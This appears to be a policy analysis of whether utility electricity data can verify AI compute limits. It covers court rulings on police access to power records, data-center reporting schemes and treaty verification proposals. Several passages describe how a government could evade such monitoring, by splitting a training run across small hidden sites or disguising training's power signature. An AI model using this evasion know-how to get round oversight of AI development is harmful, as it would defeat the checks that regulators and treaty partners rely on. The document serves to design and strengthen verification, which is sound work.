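Washington's constitution protects a person's "private affairs" as well as the home. Justice Charles Johnson reasoned that people need electricity even more than telephones, and that they reveal their use to the utility only to get service. Justice Kagan made a similar argument about phone location in *Chatrie* 29 years later. Johnson thought police needed some legal authority, but not always a warrant, because the privacy interest was minimal.

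*Maxfield* is a weaker precedent than its result suggests, because five of the nine justices thought the constitution did not protect electricity records. Only three justices joined Johnson's opinion. Justice Barbara Madsen supplied the fifth vote for the Maxfields because she thought the disclosure broke a state statute, but she agreed with the four dissenters on the constitutional question.

The statute gives more reliable protection. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Public utility districts and municipally owned electrical utilities* (2007), police who want a customer's records must state in writing that they suspect that particular person of a crime and reasonably believe the records could help show whether the suspicion is true. Courts must exclude evidence obtained without such a statement from criminal trials. Police cannot make a Sacramento-style request under this rule,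 because they cannot name a suspect until they have seen the list.

However, the rule covers only public utilities, not private ones. *Maxfield* had the same limit, and Justice Richard Guy complained in dissent that cannabis growers could use the decision as a guide to where to set up. The rule also excludes evidence only from criminal proceedings, so it would not by itself keep improperly obtained records out of a civil case, such as one over a fine. Sacramento's police used their lists mostly to impose civil penalties.

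Courts in Idaho (1993), Colorado (1994) and Alaska (1996) ruled the other way, although all three states interpret their constitutions as protecting privacy more than the Fourth Amendment does. In *Samson v. State*, the Alaska Court of Appeals case, police had used a warrant to get Michael Samson's power records from Golden Valley, the cooperative that later lost the federal subpoena case. The judges had already found that the warrant lacked probable cause, but they upheld the use of the records because they thought Samson had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them.

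The Alaska judges adopted the Idaho court's reasoning that power records show only how much electricity a house used. High use could mean a hot tub, an arc welder, a kiln or poor insulation. That reasoning fits monthly totals but is out of date for hourly readings, which can show when people get up and when the house is empty.

Alaska judge David Mannheimer also noticed that the ruling left nobody able to object to a search of the utility's files, because the customer could not challenge it and the utility would not be a party to the customer's trial. He warned that police might become careless as a result, and said the court would have to reconsider the rule if it saw repeated violations.

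### Canada's top court

Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects against unreasonable search and seizure. In *R. v. Plant* (1993), police in Calgary had received an anonymous tip about a cannabis farm. They looked up the house's electricity use through a computer link to the city utility and found it was four times the average for comparable homes. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the police did not need a warrant to check these records. The majority said that section 8 protects a "biographical core" of personal information, such as details of a person's lifestyle, and that a consumption total reveals very little of this information. Justice Beverley McLachlin disagreed on this point because she thought the records could reveal what goes on inside a home.

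The court considered the question again in *R. v. Gomboc* (2010), which involved much more detailed data. Calgary police suspected that Daniel Gomboc was growing cannabis and, without a warrant, asked the utility, Enmax, to install a digital recording ammeter on the line to his house. The device records current over time, and after about five days its graph showed a repeating cycle typical of a grow house. Police used the graph to get a search warrant. The court found, by seven votes to two, that they had not violated section 8.

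Of the seven judges who ruled against Gomboc, four thought the graph revealed too little about his private life to count as a search in these circumstances. The other three thought such data could be private, but ruled against him because an Alberta regulation let utilities give customer information to police unless the customer had asked them not to, and he had not asked. McLachlin, by then chief justice, dissented with one colleague. Five of the nine judges therefore thought detailed load data deserved protection, at least where no regulation removed it.

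*Gomboc* is the closest precedent from any top court for putting a fast meter on a suspected AI site, because the utility installed the meter only at the request of police. Lower courts have followed it. Canadian Lawyer's *Data collected from marijuana traffickers not subject to reasonable expectation of privacy* describes the case of Jenna Andrus, from whom police seized 164 marijuana plants and a large sum of money. Andrus argued that the utility Enmax had acted as an agent of the Calgary police, but Alberta's appeal court found the facts similar to those in *Gomboc* and rejected the argument.

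Canada's Supreme Court has since given more protection to records held by companies. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), it ruled that police needed legal authority to get an internet customer's name from the provider, and it did not treat the provider's contract terms as the customer's consent. A lawyer could use that decision to challenge the reasoning of the three judges who relied on the Alberta regulation. But a data center operator would have a weaker privacy claim than a householder, as in the United States.

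Some British Columbia municipalities used a 2006 law to get the addresses of homes using more than 93 kWh a day for safety inspections. That is about 2,800 kWh a month, almost exactly Sacramento's final threshold. In Surrey, police officers accompanied the electrical inspectors. The Arkinstall family refused to let the officers in, and the city cut off their power.

In *Arkinstall v. Surrey* (2010), British Columbia's appeal court ruled that inspectors could not enter a home without a warrant or consent. The ruling did not stop municipalities from using consumption data to choose which homes to inspect. An AI regulator could similarly use a lawful list of large electricity loads to choose sites, then get a warrant for each site whose operator refused a visit.

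### The mining survey that EIA withdrew

A government that requires operators to report their own electricity use avoids most of these disputes, because it does not have to search anyone's records secretly. EIA, the US energy statistics agency, tried this with cryptocurrency miners in early 2024. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed survey and take public comments before the White House budget office approves it. EIA instead received emergency approval in late January, after arguing that a rising Bitcoin price was encouraging more mining and that cold weather was straining the grid.

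The survey was compulsory, with daily fines for miners who did not answer. Miners had to report the location, number and speed of their machines, how much power they used, and who supplied it.

On 22 February 2024 the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and Riot Platforms, which runs one of the two mines at Rockdale, sued over the survey. They argued that there was no emergency, that the agency had skipped the comment period, and that the answers would expose sensitive business information. A federal judge in Waco temporarily blocked the survey the next day. On 1 March EIA settled, agreeing to withdraw the survey, destroy any answers it had received, and start again with an ordinary notice and comment period. It later dropped the survey.

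The case settled before any final ruling on EIA's powers, so it leaves largely open whether the government can make operators report. The judge issued the temporary order mainly because EIA had bypassed the normal procedure. An agency that followed that procedure would have a much stronger case, but it would need several months to get a survey approved, and some AI operators could complete a training run in that time.

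### What data centers have to report

In the United States, tech companies can choose what to disclose about their energy use because there is no standardised federal or state reporting requirement, according to *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. EIA's yearly survey of utilities adds up sales by state and type of customer, so a single data center's use can't be separated from the commercial or industrial total. Its survey of commercial buildings covers only a sample, and because EIA collects the answers for statistical purposes, it can't give a named building's data to an enforcement agency without consent.

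Texas requires more of large electricity customers. Under Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, a customer that wants to connect 75 megawatts (MW) or more must tell the utility whether it has a competing request elsewhere in the state and describe its backup generators. It must also pay at least $100,000 for an initial study. A separate Texas rule requires cryptocurrency mines above 75 MW to register with the state's utility commission and report their location, ownership and peak demand.

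NERC, which oversees grid reliability, has been working to register the operators of large computing loads. It can enforce its reliability standards only against registered companies, traditionally those that generate, transmit or distribute power. These companies must keep evidence of compliance and show it to auditors, who treat it as confidential. The registry's usefulness to a verifier would depend on the minimum size for registration. NERC registers wind and solar plants from about 20 MW, and a similar threshold for computing would cover far more sites than the Texas law does.

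The European Union has the broadest scheme. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation that implements it, data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment must report to a European database by 15 May each year. They report their location, owner and operator, the power rating of their equipment, total energy use, the computers' energy use, water use, and server capacity. Data centers used exclusively for defense or civil protection are exempt. The regulation requires the European Commission and national governments to keep each site's figures confidential, so the public sees only national and EU-wide totals.

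| Scheme | Size threshold | What is reported | How often | Who sees it | Use by AI regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA survey of utilities | None for customers | Sales by state and customer type | Yearly | Public | Free to use, but names no sites |
| EIA survey of commercial buildings | Sample only | Energy use and equipment | Every several years | EIA; public sees statistics | No, unless the respondent consents |
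| Texas large-load law | 75 MW | Competing requests, backup generators | On applying for a connection | Utility and grid operator | Probably needs a subpoena |
| Texas registration of mines | Above 75 MW | Location, owner, peak demand | Yearly | State commission and grid operator | No set route |
| NERC registration | Set by NERC's criteria | Evidence of meeting reliability standards | Continuing | NERC and its auditors | No set route; confidential |
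| EU energy reporting | 500 kW of computing equipment | Location, operator, energy use, server capacity | Yearly | Commission and national governments | Unclear; the rules provide for energy policy |

The last entry matters most because the Commission both holds the energy database and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office would not need another government's cooperation to see the reports. But the Commission collected them to improve energy efficiency, so an operator could object to their use as evidence for a fine. An explicit provision in either law would settle whether that use is allowed.

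### Matching reports to the detection steps

The European reporting threshold of 500 kW is low enough to help find training sites. At Epoch AI's estimate of 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent for Google's Omaha site, 500 kW would run about 420 H100-equivalents. These would need nearly two years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the point at which a developer must notify the Commission, so any site that could reach it faster should already be in the database. This margin will shrink as chips become more efficient. At the 0.44 kW that Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, a 500 kW site could reach 10^25 FLOP in about eight months.

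The Texas threshold is far too high for this purpose. A site just under 75 MW could hold more than 55,000 H100s and finish the same run in less than a week.

A verifier can use the register to look for hidden sites, even though their operators would not report them, by removing the declared sites from a utility's list of large, flat loads. If a utility listed 400 such loads and 340 were registered data centers or known factories, inspectors would have 60 to investigate. Failing to register would itself be a violation, and officials could prove it without finding out what the computers were doing. Many European operators missed the first reporting round in 2024, though, so at first most missing registrations would probably be due to carelessness.

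ARI wants Congress to make EIA collect standardised reports that separate computing from cooling and other electricity uses. Under its proposal, a third party would anonymise sensitive data before publication, which would protect trade secrets but leave a verifier without the addresses. A law could give an AI regulator access to the identified reports and let the public see only the anonymised ones.

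None of these schemes can show what kind of work a site does. A site drawing a steady 10 MW uses about 88 GWh in a year, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP uses 7 to 9 GWh, about a tenth as much. The annual total would be the same whether the site trained a model for a month or served customers all year. A verifier needs at least two readings a second to detect the regular rise and fall in power during training, but a yearly report provides only one reading.

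Yearly totals are slightly more useful for counting training runs. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computation used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. If a developer claimed that a run used 8 GWh at a site that reported 5 GWh for the whole year, one of the figures would have to be wrong. A site total larger than the declared use is much less informative, because a 10 MW site that declared one 8 GWh run would have about 80 GWh left over, enough for roughly ten more.

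The reports also arrive late. The one due in May covers the previous calendar year, so energy used in January 2026 need not be reported until May 2027. By comparison, the AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission. Texas collects its information before a site opens, early enough for a verifier to arrange metering, but the application describes only the load the customer plans to connect.

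## Deciding whether AI rules should use electricity data

Researchers who design AI agreements disagree about how useful electricity data is. Some would use it to find hidden sites and others only to check the work at declared sites, but none would rely on it alone.

### The role of power data in four proposals

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) described ten ways to detect secret training or secret data centers. Energy monitoring was one of five that a country could use without the suspect's consent, either by obtaining the suspect's grid data through espionage or by measuring grid activity with its own devices. Wasil and colleagues expected a reasonably accurate energy total for a site to give a reasonable estimate of the operations performed there. That was too optimistic, because the energy a chip uses per operation can vary 13-fold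 with the number format alone. They did warn that coarse measurements might reveal only large violations.

The other methods that needed no consent were satellite images, whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence. With consent, a verifier could also inspect data centers, chip factories and developers, and future chips might report their own location and use. Wasil and colleagues hoped that a combination of imperfect methods would leave few gaps.

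Three months later, Scher and Thiergart were more doubtful. They considered a site with 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They thought a state that had the chips could hide such a site, and that twenty such sites might share one large run. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a government determined to cheat could afford it. They therefore preferred tracking chips, backed by inspections and a registry of every data center that uses more than 1 MW. They still included power grid analysis, as a job for intelligence agencies.

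*Verifying International Agreements on AI* would put power meters inside declared sites. In the paper, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, any one of which could in principle verify compliance by itself if fully implemented. Three layers use hardware: security features built into the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power and similar quantities. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

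In the sensor layer, the verifier compares metered chip-hours with the declared work and re-runs samples of that work on trusted computers. Baker and colleagues treat recognising training by its power pattern only as a supplement, because it is too coarse for rules about particular kinds of training. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Baker's group does not propose searching power records for hidden sites.

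The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues uses power data mostly at the start, to help find clusters. Countries would have 120 days to locate every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a monitored site, and would then update their registers at least every 90 days. The draft rates eleven methods for this search, including power monitoring. Power monitoring gets the top rating when one country checks another, but only for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. When a government searches its own territory, the rating drops to "somewhat useful" even for clusters of 100,000, presumably because a government can demand sales records.

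### Four designs

A government could bring electricity data into AI rules in at least four ways.

| Design | What it can detect | Whose agreement it needs | Main cost | Who loses privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk search of utility customers | Large, flat, unexplained loads | The utility's, or a court order | Following up false flags | Everyone whose records analysts examine |
| Registration of large loads | Operators who fail to register | None, once a law requires it | Paperwork and spot checks | Large operators |
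| Verifier's own meters at declared sites | Undeclared training, or more chip-hours than the declared work explains | The operator's, and its government's | Meters, guards and analysis | The operator |
| One state watching another from outside | Sites of about 10,000 H100s or more | Nobody's | Satellites and intelligence staff | The country under observation |

Registration is the best place to start. Scher and Thiergart think a government with strong political will could set up their registry in less than a year, although it would have to cover thousands or tens of thousands of sites. Utilities have asked customers about their computing before. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's provincial utility, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining that starts at 50 kW of installed capacity. It can refuse an incomplete or incorrect application. If it discovers within five years that a customer is mining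 on a connection requested for another purpose, the customer must pay different connection costs. An AI rule could use nearly the same wording, with "training" in place of "mining".

A bulk search should wait for the register, which lets analysts set aside every declared load. It should also cover only large loads, because the law protects household records most strongly.

The cost of a verifier's own meters depends on how close they are to the chips. A site with 100,000 H100s might need a handful of meters on its supply lines, 12,500 for one on each eight-chip server, or 100,000 for one on each chip. Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure the power draw of a whole data center, while precise readings from single chips could require altering the servers. Closer meters give a more accurate count of chip-hours, but they cost more and reveal more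 about the operator's work.

Observation from outside is the only one of the four that works without any agreement, but substations and transmission lines show only how much power a site could draw. A treaty could make this observation easier. Scher and colleagues point out that arms control agreements such as SALT I and START I forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring. An AI agreement could likewise forbid interfering with the observation of power lines, substations and cooling equipment.

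### Testing the case for power data

Supporters can argue that large-scale computing needs a lot of power, that power use is hard to fake, and that a meter works even if no one trusts the operator. If all of this were true, a verifier could catch every large violation without relying on the operator's statements.

Large-scale computing needs a lot of power, but proposals differ a thousandfold on what counts as large. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds of four proposed agreements. The ban on training starts at 10^24 FLOP in the treaty draft, at 10^25 in a second proposal, and at 10^27 in the other two. On H100s, a run of 10^27 FLOP would use 700 to 900 GWh, and 100,000 chips would need more than nine months at 100 to 130 MW to finish it. A verifier would be unlikely to miss that, but a run of 10^24 FLOP would use a thousandth as much energy and be easier to miss.

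The two proposals with the highest thresholds also limit how fast anyone may compute. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would ban computing above 10^19 FLOP per second and require a licence above 10^17. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre sets both limits ten times higher. An H100 peaks at about 10^15, so the limits convert easily into sites and loads:

| Speed limit (FLOP per second) | Proposal and rule | H100s | Load |
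|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | Aguirre: ban | 100,000 | 100–130 MW |
| 10^19 | Miotti and colleagues: ban | 10,000 | 10–13 MW |
| 10^18 | Aguirre: licence | 1,000 | 1–1.3 MW |
| 10^17 | Miotti and colleagues: licence | 100 | 100–130 kW |

Electricity records could help enforce both bans, at least against operators who do not hide. They would be a poor way to enforce the licensing rules and useless for the lowest one.

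At the largest sites, an alarm based on electricity use would also come too late to stop a banned training run, however good the meter. On Scher and colleagues' favourable assumptions about chip performance, 100,000 H100s would exceed the draft treaty's limit in under three hours, and 10,000 would do so in a little over a day. The draft therefore puts inspectors in the data centers and requires their written approval before training above 10^22 FLOP. Power data could still show afterwards that something had happened, which might deter a government that feared exposure.

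**A site's total power use is hard to fake.** Chips cannot calculate without drawing current, so a meter on every supply line puts a ceiling on the chip-hours a site can have used. But the verifier has to know about every line, and Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting for unmetered cables and generators and comparing the readings with the site's cooling equipment.

The purpose of energy use is much easier to misrepresent than the amount. Disguising training in the tests took a lot of extra compute, up to 93% more in one case, which would deter most companies. A government that believed its security was at stake might well accept the extra compute.

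Energy data has been used to question official claims before. Wasil and colleagues mention economists who compared China's reported economic growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were too high. Such a comparison is informative as long as nobody adjusts both sets of numbers to match. A verifier cannot count on that if it gets its electricity records from a utility that the suspected government controls.

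**A verifier who owns the meter does not have to trust the operator's readings.** But the verifier needs permission to install it, and the operator may fear that a foreign device is there to spy or to sabotage the site. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose a single simple, open design that every party uses and examines. Operators could take apart a random sample of the devices, and inspectors would read the logs on site under supervision, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

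The verifier also has to trust the recordings of innocent work used to set its alarm threshold. So a meter reduces the trust each side needs in the other but doesn't eliminate it.

The case for using electricity data in AI rules is strong when the site is known and has a single metered supply, and the rule sets a high threshold. For hidden sites, the case depends on who controls the utility, and for low thresholds it mostly fails.

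### Testing the objections

**Most alarms would be false because violations are rare.** Even an accurate detector can flag more innocent sites than guilty ones. The stakes would be much higher under a treaty than they were for Sacramento's householders. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets a country respond to "credible evidence" of a forbidden project with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the site. The treaty's governing council would review each action, but the draft doesn't require it to do so before a strike.

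A treaty could deal with this by stating that a power reading justifies only a question or an inspection. That works well for a suspected hidden site, because an inspector will see at once whether the building is a data center. It works less well for a declared site with a suspicious load, because the inspector will find the declared chips but still not know what they had been running. To find out, the inspector needs job logs and a re-run of the declared work.

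An agency that obtains electricity records to look for AI sites will find other uses for them, and other agencies will ask for them too. Sacramento's search extended to smaller and smaller loads over the years, and neighbouring police forces joined in. Baker and colleagues also warn that unrestrained verification could concentrate information and power, and they would limit it to operators that use thousands of chips for months.

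A size limit, such as 1 MW, is the best protection here as well, because it would leave out almost every home. More efficient chips will give officials a good reason to lower the limit every few years, so it would be safer in a statute, which only a legislature could change, than in an agency's rules. With this limit, nobody could use electricity records to enforce the treaty draft's cap of 16 H100s, but they would be a poor tool for finding clusters that small anyway.

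**Detailed readings expose secrets.** Operators may fear that such readings would reveal their training schedules or even their models. Scher and Thiergart add that some large data centers run governments' classified networks, so a state may refuse all inspectors, whatever their purpose.

The verifier can limit itself to slow readings, and software at the site could analyse them and report only whether the load matched the declaration. An operator that has already declared its training runs reveals little more when they are confirmed. These measures do not help with a site whose existence is secret, and Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI chips in sensitive military facilities.

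**The sites to be found will shrink.** This is the most serious objection, and the numbers are worse than chip efficiency alone suggests. On top of the 1.6-fold yearly gain in chips' performance per watt, Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Together these reduce the power needed for a given ability by a factor of 4.8 a year:

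| Years from now | Power needed to train a model of the same ability in the same time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 MW |
| 1 | 21 MW |
| 2 | 4.3 MW |
| 3 | 0.9 MW |

On this estimate, the size of site to look for falls about 110-fold in three years, from the scale of an aluminium smelter to that of a hospital. The treaty draft plans a review conference every three years, so the whole drop would happen between one review and the next. Its technical body could lower the thresholds sooner, but the smaller sites would be no easier to find.

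How much this matters depends on the purpose of the rule. Better algorithms don't affect a rule that sets a fixed computation threshold, although lawmakers may have to lower the threshold to keep up. Scher and Thiergart also describe a "performance effect": developers with the most computing power benefit from the same improvements, so they tend to keep the most capable models. If a rule is meant to cover whichever models are currently the most capable, a verifier can keep looking for the largest sites, which will still draw a lot of power. If it is meant to prevent anyone from obtaining a particular dangerous ability, power data will help for only a few years. The treaty draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, partly to slow the decline in the usefulness of power data.

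### Chip records, inspectors and insiders

In the treaty draft, Scher and colleagues use their judgement, not measurements, to rate how useful each method would be for one country checking another. Koopmanschap and Barten consider power records less useful than Scher and colleagues do, especially if the operator is hiding its activity.

| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
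|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain tracking | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | – | – |
| Power monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | – | – | – |

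Chip tracking should come first in any international agreement. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, and the records cover those chips at sites of any size. They also note that AI used under 20% of data center power when they wrote, so a regime built around large data centers would spend most of its effort on buildings without AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if every new chip goes into a monitored site, the search for hidden sites has to succeed only once, for the chips that already exist.

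Power data can help track existing chips. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. These chips are missing from honest sales records, but they still need electricity. With servers and cooling, they would draw between 100 MW and 1.3 GW in total. Most are probably scattered among ordinary data centers, where they would not stand out, but anyone who gathered 10,000 of them in one building would create a load of 10 MW or more that could not be matched to registered chips.

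Suppose chip records would miss 30% of hidden sites and a search of power records would miss 50%. If the errors were unrelated, only 15% of the sites would escape both. But an operator who avoids one set of records will probably try to avoid the other, so the real figure would lie between 15% and 30%. Even at 30%, where the power search finds no additional sites, the only loss would be the cost of the search.

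Inspections give the firmest evidence but are the scarcest resource. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each a year. At that rate, a verifier would need more than three years to visit 60 unexplained loads. Power data can help the verifier choose which to visit first. Scher and colleagues note that governments may share this data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

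Whistleblowers can reveal things that electricity meters can't record, such as the purpose of a training run or an order to falsify a declaration. Large projects have many potential informants. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Rewards can also be large. Three people who reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money received $83 million between them after the bank paid $415 million to settle the case. But a government could staff a secret project with a small, loyal and closely watched team, and fewer people will know about any given run as AI takes over more of the engineering. The reliability of power meters does not depend on the number of staff.

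The right mix of monitoring methods depends on the adversary. Scher and Thiergart concede that watching data centers may be enough for domestic rules, where most companies obey the law and the government can compel the utility to cooperate. A domestic regulator could reasonably make registration of large loads its main tool and put its own meters at the few largest sites. Between rival states, chip tracking and inspections have to be the main tools, and power data can help check whether the other side's chip register is complete.

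### Where the US–China talks stand

A treaty on the scale of the draft would need the United States and China, which have only begun to talk. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control".

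US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included this. None of these commitments limits training or computing capacity, so there is no limit yet to check with electricity data.

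Scher and colleagues outline six stages from the present to their treaty. The autumn's announcements resemble the first two, which consist of joint declarations and secure channels between officials. The second stage also includes a yearly confidential exchange of data center locations and capacities. Electricity would matter from then on, because each country could compare the other's list with the substations and cooling equipment visible from above, and ask about any site that seemed able to draw far more power than its declared capacity required.

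Meters inside the sites would take longer. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a method for recognising declared work by its power signature could be ready in under two years, given strong political support. The treaty draft gives two to five years for tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips. If the two governments agreed on limits next year, they would have to begin with inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers, which need no new technology. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs with volunteer companies before then. A field test of a building meter would be among the cheapest pilots, and it would replace simulated error rates with measured ones.
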